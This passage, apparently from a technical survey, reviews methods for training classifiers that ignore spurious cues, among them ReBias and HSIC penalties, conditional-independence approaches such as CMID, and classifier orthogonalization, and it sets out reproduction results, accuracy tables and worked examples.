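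The rerun roughly confirmed the ReBias scores, which differ from the originals by at most 2.2 percentage points. But at 0.997 the ordinary baseline reached 48.6% instead of 33.4%, which cuts the gain from 31 points to 13. The original paper's appendix suggests why, as it reports a standard error of 12.1 points for the 33.4%, compared with 0.8 for ReBias. At this level, some ordinary training runs evidently learn a lot about the digits and others very little, so an average of three runs is a poor guide to the typical result.

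Chakraborty and Das state that their results are within 1% of the published ones, but only four of the 12 unbiased accuracies that both papers report are within one percentage point. This count leaves out the biased network, which scored 10% throughout. The largest gap is for RUBi at 0.995, which scored 65.8% in the rerun and 90.4% in the original. The statement is true of the accuracies on test data with the same skew as the training data, but these are nearly all 100% and don't measure bias.

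More importantly, Chakraborty and Das found that the gain vanishes at correlations of 0.99 and below. Ordinary training was slightly ahead at all five correlations tested in that range, by 0.1 to 0.5 points. A few hundred bias-conflicting images seem to be enough for an ordinary network to learn the digits, and the penalty then only hinders learning. They suspect that Biased MNIST is too simple because its one cue is so easy to identify, and they leave open whether ReBias would help at moderate correlations on harder data.

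ReBias's performance also depends partly on the optimiser. In results quoted in the original paper's appendix, replacing Adam, the standard choice, with a variant called AdamP raised ReBias's average accuracy on Biased MNIST from 61.9% to 68.0%. The appendix gives no figures for ordinary training with AdamP, so it is unclear how much of this improvement comes from removing bias.

### Photographs and videos

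Nobody has labelled the textures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so Bahng and colleagues needed a substitute for unbiased test data. They took nine broad classes, extracted texture features from the early layers of another network and used them to sort the pictures into nine clusters. Their unbiased accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each combination of class and cluster with more than ten pictures.

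They used three other test sets. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an ordinary network got wrong, often because of a misleading background. ImageNet-C contains pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage. For videos, they trained on ten classes of human action from the Kinetics dataset and tested on Mimetics, in which mime artists perform the same actions without the usual scenery. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with standard errors over three runs where the paper gives them.

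| Test data | Biased network | Ordinary training | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, same skew as training | 67.7 ± 0.3 | 90.8 ± 0.6 | 91.9 ± 1.7 |
| ImageNet, averaged over textures | 65.9 ± 0.3 | 88.8 ± 0.6 | 90.5 ± 1.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 18.8 ± 1.1 | 24.9 ± 1.1 | 29.6 ± 1.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 31.7 | 54.2 | 57.5 |
| Kinetics, same skew as training | 50.7 ± 3.3 | 54.5 ± 3.2 | 55.8 ± 3.1 |
| Mimetics | 18.4 ± 2.3 | 18.9 ± 0.4 | 22.4 ± 1.3 |

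ReBias scored higher than ordinary training on every test, including those with the same skew as the training data. The gains on ImageNet-A and Mimetics are more than twice their standard errors. The gain from 88.8% to 90.5% on texture-averaged ImageNet is no larger than the standard error of the ReBias score alone. In the optimiser comparison, ReBias with Adam scored 92.6% on this test, so the two reported ReBias scores differ by 2.1 points, which is more than the gain over ordinary training.

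It is also unclear whether the ImageNet gains come from less reliance on texture. BagNet18 loses only 1.8 points when the test averages over textures. If it used only texture and the clusters captured that texture, its accuracy should have fallen to about 11%, which is chance for nine classes. Either BagNet18 also uses much of the signal, or the clusters miss most of what it uses. The first explanation is plausible because a patch 43 pixels wide can easily hold an eye or a paw. Burgert and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks depend heavily on local shape also supports this explanation. BagNet18 captures more of what ordinary networks use than HEX's descriptor does, but a good classifier should keep some of that information.

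A second analysis in the appendix raises the same doubt. Four of the nine classes have a dominant texture, meaning one texture cluster contains more than 30% of the class's images. Ordinary training scored 90.6% on those four classes and 86.3% on the other five, while ReBias scored 94.8% and 90.4% respectively. Bahng and colleagues present this as evidence that ReBias overcomes the bias, but the gap between the two groups barely changed, from 4.3 points to 4.4. ReBias improved both groups by about the same amount, which could also have happened if the penalty had simply produced better features for all classes.

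Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the ImageNet results. Their graphics card had too little memory for the original batch size of 128, so they used 16. The gradients grew uncontrollably after the first pass through the data, and the resulting network scored 0% on both versions of the ImageNet test. Adding up the gradients from eight small batches before each update did not help, nor did changing the optimiser, learning rate and kernel width. Bahng and colleagues told them that HSIC needs large batches and that adding up gradients is no substitute.

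This advice makes sense because HSIC compares pairs of examples within a batch. A batch of 128 contains 8,128 pairs, while eight batches of 16 contain only 960. But batch size can't fully explain the failed reproduction, because BagNet18 trained without any HSIC term also scored 0% on the texture-averaged test, and the ordinary network reached 5.9% on ImageNet-A instead of 24.9%. Chakraborty and Das had to assemble the nine-class dataset themselves, so something in their data or evaluation probably differed from the original too.

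### Comparisons in later papers

Later papers often include ReBias as a baseline, and their ordinary networks are much stronger at the level where ReBias once had its largest gain. At $\rho = 0.997$ on Biased MNIST, *BAdd* (2024) lists 62.5% for ordinary training and 65.8% for ReBias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) lists the same 65.8% for ReBias but 66.1% for ordinary training, so ReBias no longer has an advantage there. The ReBias scores in the two papers match to the decimal at every level they share, which suggests that they come from a common source and not from two separate tests. At 0.999, ReBias still scores higher than ordinary training in *BAdd*, 26.5% to 11.8%, but an accuracy of 26.5% is of little practical use.

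Methods that use labels for the cue do far better. BAdd trains a network to recognise the background colour and adds its features to the main network's during training. The colour features are enough to classify the bias-aligned images, so the main network's own features improve mostly by learning from the bias-conflicting ones. A final step removes the colour features and retrains the classifier. This reached 91.7% at 0.999, and two other methods that use colour labels reached about 90%. *Bias In, Bias Out?* uses the labels only to decide which parts of a trained network to delete. At 0.997 the remaining network scored 90.8% without any change to its weights, so the ordinary network had learned usable features of the digits even though its predictions followed the colour. None of these methods would work for a cue that nobody can label, which is the case ReBias was designed for.

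Corrupted CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in which each class usually comes with its own kind of image damage. When 5% of the training images are bias-conflicting, ReBias raises unbiased accuracy from 39.4% to 43.4%, which *Marginal Debiased Network for Fair Visual Recognition* (2024) calls a marginal improvement. When only 0.5% are bias-conflicting, ReBias scores 22.3% in BAdd's table, slightly below the 23.1% for ordinary training. The pattern on Biased MNIST was the opposite, with ReBias helping only at the strongest correlations. The baseline for the 5% result is again questionable, because ordinary training scores 47.2% at that level in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, well above ReBias. HEX scores between 13.9% and 16.0% in the same table, below ordinary training at every level, even though the cue here does affect texture.

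### The penalty without the contest

HSIC also has uses outside image recognition. In *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) apply it to systems that recommend films and music. They first train a biased representation of each user to predict the user's gender, then fix it and penalise the HSIC between it and the representation that the recommender learns. Because the dataset records gender, they don't have to approximate the cue by restricting an architecture, or keep training the biased representation alongside the recommender.

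The fairness score compares how often each item appears among the top ten recommendations for men and for women, with 0 meaning no difference. On a film dataset, the score fell from 0.292 for a standard recommender to 0.118, while the quality of the recommendations rose slightly. On a music dataset, it fell from 0.286 to 0.102. The system also deletes some of the user–item links it identifies as sensitive and masks individual features, so HSIC accounts for only part of the improvement in fairness.

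The same comparison includes FairIB, an earlier method based on HSIC, and FairRec, which combines adversarial training with an orthogonality penalty. FairIB was fairer on both datasets, scoring 0.141 against FairRec's 0.154 for films and 0.132 against 0.140 for music (lower is fairer), and its recommendations were at least as good on the main quality measure. This result is consistent with gender having non-linear effects that orthogonality misses, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

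Large batches are needed, but computation limits their size. HSIC requires a similarity table with a row and a column for every example, and Xu and colleagues estimate that the time per training pass grows with the cube of the number of examples compared. *SCL-GNN* (2026) uses HSIC on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, to measure how strongly a node's predicted class depends on its representation. It reduces the computation by working in a finite-dimensional space, where an ordinary matrix norm can replace the Hilbert-Schmidt norm.

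## Requiring independence only within each class

ReBias penalises dependence between the two networks over the whole training set. In skewed data, the biased model's output tracks the label, so an accurate main model's output must also depend on the biased model's output. Full marginal independence therefore limits accuracy, more so as the cue becomes more reliable. Several methods avoid this by requiring independence only among examples that share a label.

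### How much accuracy marginal independence costs

Suppose a training set has 500 frogs and 500 birds, and 90% of each appear against their usual background, swamp for frogs and sky for birds. The 500 swamp pictures show 450 frogs and 50 birds, and the 500 sky pictures show 50 frogs and 450 birds. If the main model's answers are independent of the background, it answers "frog" equally often in both halves, $k$ times in each. It must miss at least $450-k$ frogs in the swamp pictures and call at least $k-50$ birds frogs in the sky pictures. These errors add up to 400 whatever $k$ is, so the model gets at most 600 of the 1,000 pictures right.

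More generally, let the cue agree with a balanced binary label with probability $r \geq 0.5$, and let $p$ be the share of "frog" answers on each background. The error rate is at least $|r-p|$ in the swamps and at least $|p-(1-r)|$ in the sky. The two distances add up to at least $2r-1$, and each background makes up half of the data, so

$$\text{accuracy} \;\leq\; 1-\tfrac{1}{2}(2r-1) \;=\; 1.5-r.$$

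Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove the general version in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. An independent predictor's error rates on any two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels, which is 0.8 in the frog example. Better features don't lower this bound, because it depends only on those shares.

The limit holds even if the frog's shape identifies it perfectly, and a model can reach 60% only by using the background. When shape and background are unrelated within each class, a model that looks only at shape can be independent of the background only if its answers are also unrelated to the label. Its accuracy is then 50%. To do better, it has to use the background in reverse, for example by calling some of the birds in the sky frogs so that both backgrounds get the same number of "frog" answers.

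Requiring independence only within each class still permits 100% accuracy, because a perfect model labels all 500 frogs "frog", and a constant output is independent of everything. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made this argument about fairness in decisions such as lending, where a protected attribute such as race takes the place of the cue. If repayment rates differ between groups, marginal independence (*demographic parity*) rules out even a perfect predictor of repayment, which conditional independence (*equalized odds*) always allows.

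Defenders of marginal methods can reply that penalties like the one in ReBias don't enforce full independence. Zhao and Gordon's bound is looser when independence is partial. If the shares of "frog" answers on the two backgrounds differ by $\delta$, the limit on accuracy rises to $1.5-r+\delta/2$. At $r=0.9$, a difference of 0.4 allows 80% accuracy and a difference of 0.8 allows 100%.

Their experiment shows that a moderate penalty can remove most of the dependence with little loss of accuracy. They predicted from census records whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did, and trained an adversary to recover gender from the network's features. Without the adversary, the error was 15.7%, and the shares of men and women with a positive prediction differed by 18.9 percentage points. An adversarial weight of 5 reduced the difference to 3.2 points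 and raised the error to only 16.6%. A weight of 50 reduced the difference by only 0.4 points more and raised the error to 20.1%. But gender and income are only loosely related in these data. With a cue that is right 90% of the time, a difference of 3.2 points would limit accuracy to 61.6%. To be accurate with such a cue, a marginal method has to leave most of the dependence in place, and the right weight is hard to find without unbiased validation data.

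Conditional independence has a different weakness. If every frog is in a swamp and every bird is in the sky, the background never varies within a class, so a model that uses only the background also satisfies the condition.

### A conditional penalty on a recorded cue

*Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) applies the within-class condition to a cue whose value is recorded for every training image, such as the colour of an animal's fur. The penalty compares the main network's features directly with the recorded cue, so the method doesn't need a biased network.

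They justify the condition with a model of how people collect data. The signal determines the label, and the picture contains both the signal and the cue. In the training set, the signal also influences the cue, because people choose pictures for the signal, regardless of what else the pictures contain. One of their examples is a driver-assistance system that estimates the risk of aquaplaning. Driving on flooded roads is dangerous, so engineers take the pictures of flooded roads at a special facility, whose background becomes a cue. On public roads, the link between flooding and that background disappears. The model doesn't fit a system that predicts absence from work, where the cue is the employee's sex, because pregnancy links sex to absence both in the training data and when the system is in use.

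In the linear case, the proof is short. Let the signal be a number $S$, the label $L=\zeta S$ and the cue $B=\alpha S+\text{noise}$. A perfect classifier outputs $L$, whose covariance with the cue is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L,B)=\zeta\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(S).$$

When the training set is skewed, the marginal penalty is non-zero even for a perfect classifier, so it pushes against the correct answer. The conditional penalty is zero for a perfect classifier, because subtracting everything the label predicts from its output leaves nothing that could correlate with the cue. The theorem shows that a perfect classifier satisfies the condition, but not that a classifier satisfying it has stopped using the cue.

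Real classifiers also give scores that vary within a class, which the linear proof leaves out. The paper's preprint, *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data* (2021), mentions that dermatologists sometimes draw a scale next to a skin lesion they suspect is malignant. Suppose they do this mainly for the worst-looking lesions. A network that examined only the lesion would then be more confident about malignant lesions with a scale than about those without. The conditional penalty would penalize this difference as if the network relied on the scale, which would discourage the network from using how bad the lesion looks.

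Reimers and colleagues turn the condition into a training loss in three ways:

- Conditional mutual information, which measures how much the features reveal about the cue once the label is known. They estimate the necessary probability densities from each batch by placing a small Gaussian bump on every example.
- A conditional version of HSIC, which reduces the part of the similarity tables that the label explains before comparing them.
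- A maximum partial correlation. Two small networks transform the features and the cue so that they correlate as strongly as possible after subtracting what the label predicts, and the main network learns to make that correlation small. With two classes, this is weaker than conditional independence, because a positive relation among frogs can cancel a negative one among birds.

The experiment comparing the marginal and conditional versions used tiny images of crosses and squares. Every cross in the training set was green and every square violet, while shape and colour were unrelated in the test set. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent, averaged over 100 random starting points, first with shape as the label and colour as the cue, then with the roles swapped.

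| Penalty | Shape, marginal | Shape, conditional | Colour, marginal | Colour, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 58.3 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| HSIC | 74.4 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 86.8 |
| Maximum correlation | 75.7 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 86.7 |

Ordinary training scored 81.9% on shape and 79.1% on colour. The conditional version beat the marginal one in all six comparisons, by 3.8 to 27.8 points.

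The gain over ordinary training is harder to explain, because colour and shape match perfectly in the training set, and conditional independence should not help in that case. However, the recorded cue was a measured number, such as the image's average colour, so it may have varied a little within each class. Reimers and colleagues also chose their settings by accuracy on unbiased validation images, which gave them information the training set lacks.

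Their test on photographs of cats and dogs used a cue with two values, dark and light fur. They built eleven training sets, varying the share of dogs with dark fur from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and giving the same share of cats light fur. At 0% and 100%, where fur colour and species match perfectly, every method scored between 59% and 63%, and conditional HSIC gave no clear gain. In the eight skewed sets between these extremes, ordinary training averaged 83.4%, marginal HSIC 81.6% and conditional HSIC 84.2%. Conditional HSIC beat marginal HSIC in all eight, but its largest gain over ordinary training was 1.8 points. Most of its advantage over marginal HSIC therefore came from avoiding the drop in scores that marginal HSIC caused.

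Conditional dependence is also harder to estimate. Reimers and colleagues report that random variation in small samples affects conditional tests more than marginal ones. If 5% of examples are bias-conflicting, for instance, a batch of 64 contains only about three of them across all the classes.

### A conditional penalty against a deliberately simple model

When nobody has recorded the cue, a simple model can sometimes substitute for it. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness* (Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan, 2024) assumes that bias cues are simple features that still predict the label. Its method, Conditional Mutual Information Debiasing (CMID), first trains a model too simple to learn the signal well, then trains the main model with a penalty on the conditional mutual information between the two models' predictions.

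They tested the assumption on Waterbirds, pictures of land birds and waterbirds in which most birds appear on the matching background. A shallow network identified the background as land or water 78.4% of the time, but identified the type of bird, with the background removed, only 60.4% of the time. When they trained it to identify the type of bird from the full pictures, it was 93.3% accurate on the training data and 54.9% accurate on test data with balanced backgrounds, so it had evidently relied on the background.

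For two-class problems, the penalty is

$$I(M;M_s\mid Y)=\sum_y p(y)\sum_{m,m'}p(m,m'\mid y)\log\frac{p(m,m'\mid y)}{p(m\mid y)\,p(m'\mid y)},$$

where $m$ and $m'$ are the predictions of the main and simple models. In the frog example, a simple model that uses only the background calls 450 of the 500 frogs "frog". If the main model gives the same answers, frogs contribute 0.325 to the inner sum, using natural logarithms. If it recognises all 500 frogs, or misses 10% of them on each background, they contribute zero.

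Counting predictions gives no gradient, so CMID replaces each yes-or-no prediction with a smooth function of the model's probability $x$:

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-12.5(x-0.5)}}.$$

A probability of 0.6 then counts as 0.78 of a "frog" answer, and a probability of 1 counts as almost a whole one.

Vasudeva and colleagues also analyse a linear model with several signals and one cue, all independent of one another within each class. If $v_s$ and $v_c$ are the amounts that the signals and the cue add to the variance of the model's output within a class, the conditional mutual information is $\tfrac12\log(1+v_c/v_s)$. Reducing it towards zero therefore pushes the cue's weight towards zero. The formula assumes the cue is normally distributed within each class. This is not quite true in their set-up, but the conclusion still holds. The same within-class independence allows a closed-form correction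 that divides one classifier's probabilities by another's.

The smooth penalty can have an effect even when the cue is perfect, because the simple model's confidence may still vary within a class. On data like the slab datasets described earlier, CMID made the network use both the simple and the complex feature, but it needed penalty weights of 150 and 3,000, compared with 3 to 8 for coloured digits.

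Those digits came from a two-class version of Colored MNIST with 25% of the labels flipped at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can score at most 75%. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training scored 16.4% and CMID 68.9%. With a small patch as a second cue, the scores were 14.0% and 59.4%. On microscope images of tissue from a hospital outside the training set, CMID detected tumours with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for ordinary training.

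The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on four standard tests. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified. Group DRO uses cue labels during training to reduce the worst group's loss.

| Dataset | Label and cue | Ordinary training | JTT | CMID | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type, background | 72.6 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 91.4 |
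| CelebA | Hair colour, gender | 47.2 | 81.1 | 75.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences, negation | 67.9 | 72.6 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity, group mentioned | 57.4 | 69.3 | 74.8 | 69.9 |

CMID improved on ordinary training on every dataset but beat JTT only on CivilComments. It also lowered average accuracy, from 97.3% to 88.6% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 84.5% on CelebA. Although CMID trains without cue labels, Vasudeva and colleagues used a validation set with them to choose among trained models, so the method still had an unbiased reference.

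They describe CMID as not very effective on CelebA and attribute this to the assumption that the cue is simpler to learn than the signal. On a balanced sample, a simple model recognised gender (the cue) 88.3% of the time and hair colour (the signal) 84.3% of the time, so the cue was hardly easier to learn. Their explanation is consistent with CMID scoring below JTT. But CMID gained 28.1 points over ordinary training, its largest gain in the table, so the penalty seems to help even when the simple model captures some of the signal.

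A cue is probably harder to remove when it is more complex than the signal. Marty and colleagues built such a cue by adding pixel patterns to digit images, using a different bank of patterns for each data source. A network has to memorise many patterns to exploit it. A simple model would probably miss this cue, and a penalty against that model would then do nothing to remove it.

The choice of simple model matters on Waterbirds too. A linear model was too weak to detect the background, and pre-trained deep networks learned about the birds as well as the background, so the shallow network worked best. With a vision transformer as the main model, CMID raised worst-group accuracy only from 67.3% to 70.1%.

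A specialised biased network can do better if the kind of cue is known. On ten-class Colored MNIST with a 95% correlation, Vasudeva and colleagues list 97.0% for ReBias, 87.1% for CMID and 74.6% for HEX. They give no figure for ordinary training, which may also do well at this level of correlation.

### Which independence fits which causal structure

The argument for conditional independence assumes that the signal can determine the label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that marginal independence is the right requirement in some other cases. They start from the goal that a prediction should not change if we change the cue and leave everything else fixed, which they call *counterfactual invariance*. Nobody can observe the same review written with a different sentiment, so they derive what such a predictor must satisfy in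 ordinary data. The answer depends on how the data arose:

- The label causes the input. A film's star rating shapes the text of its review, and so does its genre, which is the cue. The part of the text that genre doesn't affect is related to genre only through the rating. An invariant predictor is therefore independent of genre among reviews with the same rating.
- The input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links cue and label. Readers decide from a review's text whether it is helpful, and the cue is its sentiment. Book reviews may be both more positive and more likely to get "helpful" votes. An invariant predictor is then marginally independent of sentiment. Looking only at helpful reviews would create a dependence, as in the earlier example of the two coin flips.
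- The input causes the label, and the way people selected the data links cue and label. If the link is purely spurious and there is no hidden common cause, the right requirement is again conditional independence.

The accuracy limit still applies in the second case, but there the penalty doesn't cause it. The type of product affects the votes directly, so even the best predictor that ignores sentiment cannot match the labels perfectly. Photographs of animals are closer to the first case, because the animal determines the picture.

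Veitch and colleagues tested both requirements by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon clothing reviews, with star ratings as a stand-in for sentiment, the cue. Their penalty measures the distance between the distributions of the model's outputs for the two values of the cue, either over all reviews (the marginal penalty) or within each class (the conditional penalty). They then tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. When the label was helpfulness, the marginal penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap. When the label was whether the product belonged to the "Clothing" category, which influences the text, the conditional penalty made predictions less sensitive and the marginal penalty made them more sensitive. The marginal penalty for helpfulness and the conditional penalty for category also gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed.

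The same held on MultiNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. The conditional penalty clearly improved worst-group accuracy, while the marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training. But when the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every example the same answer, which satisfies the independence condition but has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Both requirements are necessary for counterfactual invariance, but neither is sufficient, because they constrain the distribution of outputs rather than how the output responds to a change in a single review. Applying them also requires knowing the causal structure, which the data alone may not reveal. CMID uses the conditional penalty on every dataset, even CivilComments, where the text causes the label because people read the comments before labeling them as toxic. CMID still had its best result relative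 to the other methods on that dataset. Either selection created the link between toxicity and the groups mentioned, or using the wrong penalty did little harm.

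## Dividing one classifier's probabilities by another's

The conditional penalties all act during training. If the signal and the cue are already independent within each class of the data, we can instead train a classifier normally, then remove the cue's contribution by dividing the classifier's probabilities by those of a second classifier that uses only the cue. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, call this *classifier orthogonalization*. The method has no penalty weight to tune and leaves the trained network unchanged. However, the second classifier must use only the cue, and both classifiers must give accurate probabilities.

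### Orthogonal variables and three classifiers

Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two quantities computed from a picture $X$, such as a description of the background and a description of the animal. Xu and colleagues call them *orthogonal random variables* if they meet two conditions:

- Together they carry exactly the information in the picture. Formally, a smooth map with a smooth inverse turns $(Z_1, Z_2)$ into $X$.
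- They are independent within each class.

The *principal classifier* $w_1$ gives the probability of each label from $Z_1$ alone. In debiasing, $Z_1$ is the cue, so $w_1$ is the biased model. The *full classifier* $w_x$, which ordinary training is supposed to produce, uses the whole image. The *orthogonal classifier* $w_2$ uses $Z_2$ alone and is the main model.

Two linear classifiers with perpendicular weights use orthogonal variables if the points in each class are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction. The definition extends this idea to non-linear models. Xu and colleagues also prove that no other feature independent of $Z_1$ within each class adds more information about the label than $Z_2$ does.

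### Deriving the formula

Because $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent within each class, the density of a picture in class $i$ is a product of a $Z_1$ term, a $Z_2$ term and a volume factor from the change of variables. The volume factor is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compare two classes:

$$\frac{p(x\mid i)}{p(x\mid j)}=\frac{p(z_1\mid i)}{p(z_1\mid j)}\cdot\frac{p(z_2\mid i)}{p(z_2\mid j)}.$$

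Bayes' rule connects these density ratios to the classifiers' probabilities:

$$\frac{w_x(x)_i}{w_x(x)_j}=\frac{P(Y=i)}{P(Y=j)}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid i)}{p(x\mid j)},\qquad
\frac{w_1(x)_i}{w_1(x)_j}=\frac{P(Y=i)}{P(Y=j)}\cdot\frac{p(z_1\mid i)}{p(z_1\mid j)}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the $Z_1$ term and leaves only the $Z_2$ ratio. It also removes the class frequencies, which the orthogonal classifier still needs, so we multiply by them once:

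$$w_2(x)_i=\frac{P(Y=i)\,w_x(x)_i/w_1(x)_i}{\sum_j P(Y=j)\,w_x(x)_j/w_1(x)_j}.$$

Many variables could serve as $Z_2$, but Xu and colleagues prove that, under their regularity conditions, all of them give the same orthogonal classifier, so $Z_2$ doesn't have to be identified.

Suppose frogs and birds are equally common, and a picture shows a frog in a swamp. The full classifier gives "frog" a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and the principal classifier gives it 0.8, or 4 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69. If the same frog appears against the sky, the principal classifier gives "frog" a probability of only 0.2, or odds of 0.25. The animal still multiplies the odds by 2.25, so the full classifier's odds are 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56, and it predicts "bird" with 64% confidence. Dividing by the principal classifier's odds brings the probability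 of "frog" back to 0.69.

### The cost of overconfidence

If the principal classifier is overconfident and gives the frog in the swamp a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.8, its odds are 19 to 1. The quotient is then 9/19, a probability of 0.32, so the correct answer becomes wrong. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* that, with two equally common classes, the answer changes exactly when the principal classifier gives the full classifier's preferred label a higher probability than the full classifier does. The answer for the frog against the sky also changes, this time correctly, because the principal classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.8 and the full classifier gives it only 0.64.

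Small errors matter most when both classifiers are nearly certain. If the full classifier gives 0.999 and the principal classifier 0.998, the quotient is 0.67. Lowering the full probability to 0.997 reduces the quotient to 0.40. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether two classifiers are suitable for division. They must also be *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that they are right about 80% of the time when they report 80% confidence.

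Xiong and colleagues prove that once the biased model's calibration error exceeds a threshold, any further error makes the debiased answers worse. They tested the effect on methods that use the biased model to train a main model, which in theory produ

es the same quotient. One task was FEVER, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, and the biased model saw only the claim. On a test set designed to make the answer harder to guess from the claim alone, ordinary training scored 56.5%, and product of experts, the training-based version of division, scored 62.0%. Rescaling the biased model's confidence without changing its answers raised the product-of-experts score to 63.3%.

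A more flexible correction reached 65.9% but also made the biased model more accurate, so better calibration may not explain the whole gain. Improvements on image classification were inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people disagree less about whether a picture shows a bird than about whether one sentence implies another, and according to their theory, calibration should have less effect when the signal determines the label more clearly.

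### When the assumptions fail

The formula requires *overlap*, meaning that no picture or value of the cue rules out a class. If every frog is in a swamp and every bird is in the sky, both classifiers give "bird" a probability of zero in a swamp, and the formula divides zero by zero. Neural networks rarely output an exact zero, so the division usually returns a number, but that number depends on small differences between two near-certain estimates.

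Dependence within a class is harder to notice. In the earlier example, dermatologists draw a scale beside suspicious skin lesions. Suppose that malignant and benign lesions are equally common, and that 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones look bad. Dermatologists draw a scale beside 90% of the bad-looking lesions and 10% of the others, regardless of the diagnosis. Once we know how a lesion looks, the scale adds no information about the diagnosis, so an ideal full classifier already ignores it and gives every bad-looking lesion an 80% chance of being malignant.

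The scale alone still predicts the diagnosis: the chance of malignancy is 74% when it is present and 26% when it is absent. Dividing the full classifier's probabilities by these gives a bad-looking lesion a 58% chance of malignancy with a scale and 92% without one. The full classifier was unbiased, but after the correction, the presence of a scale lowers the predicted chance of malignancy.

Xu and colleagues offer a partial guarantee that orthogonal variables exist. For one class at a time, they can construct a suitable $Z_2$ by replacing each remaining coordinate with its rank among examples that share the same $Z_1$ and the same earlier coordinates. But the method needs a single $Z_2$ for all classes, so the versions built for different classes must be invertible transformations of one another. The lesion example has no such single $Z_2$.

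### Estimating the quotient from limited data

The full classifier is trained on a finite dataset. Xu and colleagues bound how much worse the resulting quotient can be than one built from the best full classifier of the same type. The bound shrinks as the dataset grows. It is larger for more flexible networks, for networks that may output probabilities close to 0 or 1, and when some inputs are very rare within a class. The bound assumes that the principal classifier is exact, so it does not cover the overconfidence problem.

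One step of the proof also fails. It assumes that when an error in the full classifier raises that classifier's loss, the quotient's loss changes by at most a constant multiple of that increase. Suppose the true probability is 50% and the full classifier gives 51%, which raises its expected loss by 0.0002. If the principal classifier gives 80%, the quotient's expected loss changes by 0.012, about 60 times as much. Halving the error halves the change in the quotient's loss but quarters the increase in the full classifier's, so no constant is large enough. The quotient should still approach its best value with more data, but perhaps more slowly than the theorem states.

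The obvious alternative is importance weighting, which trains a new classifier and multiplies each example's loss by

$$\phi(x,y)=\frac{P(Y=y)}{w_1(x)_y}.$$

With unlimited data, this produces the same orthogonal classifier. But if the background matches the animal in 99.5% of pictures, a bias-aligned picture has a weight of about 0.5 and a bias-conflicting one has a weight of 100. The few bias-conflicting pictures then dominate any batch they fall into.

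Xu and colleagues show that the variance of the weighted loss grows linearly with a measure of how much the cue's distribution within a class differs from its overall distribution. For a balanced two-valued cue that is right with probability $r$, the average squared weight is $1/(4r(1-r))$, which is 1 for an uninformative cue, 2.8 at $r=0.9$ and 50 at $r=0.995$. In their experiments, the test loss of importance weighting rose steeply as the cue became more informative or the learning rate increased, while the quotient's loss remained stable. Division does not remove the shortage of data, though, because the full classifier must still learn from the same few bias-conflicting pictures.

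*Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compares weighting with a method that builds the division into training. This method multiplies the main model's probabilities by the cue's probabilities, fits the product to the labels, and drops the multiplication after training. Both methods can use recorded cue labels or estimate the cue's probabilities with a biased network. The table gives accuracy in per cent when 0.5% of the training images are bias-conflicting.

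| Dataset | Ordinary training | Weighting, cue labels | Product, cue labels | Weighting, no cue labels | Product, no cue labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 80.2 | 96.2 | 97.4 | 95.6 | 96.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 28.0 | 36.5 | 45.5 | 45.8 | 38.4 |
| Biased CelebA | 77.4 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 87.7 |

The product did better than weighting on all three datasets when cue labels were available, but 7 points worse on Corrupted CIFAR-10 when they weren't. Weights estimated by a biased network also did 9 points better there than weights computed from the true cue labels, and variance alone can't explain that gap. Do and colleagues had to cap the weights, which could otherwise run into the thousands, and phase them in gradually on this dataset. These details probably matter as much as the choice between weighting and multiplying.

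### What the principal classifier costs

A principal classifier must use only $Z_1$. If it also uses some of the signal, the division removes that part too. The largest experiments in Xu and colleagues' paper show how much outside information it takes to build such a classifier.

They concern *style transfer*, which converts images from one collection to look as if they came from another. CycleGAN, a standard method, trains generator networks to do the conversion and discriminator networks to distinguish the results from real images. It changes everything that differs between the collections, so if collection A contains non-blond men and collection B contains blond women, it changes the hair as well as the face. Xu and colleagues wanted to change the face and keep the hair colour.

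Here, the label is the collection an image comes from, $Z_1$ is the facial appearance of gender, and $Z_2$ is hair colour. The discriminator gives the odds that an image really belongs to B. When updating the generator, Xu and colleagues multiply these odds by the orthogonal classifier's odds that the hair colour belongs to A. They prove that with an ideal discriminator, the best generator produces the faces of B with the hair colours of A.

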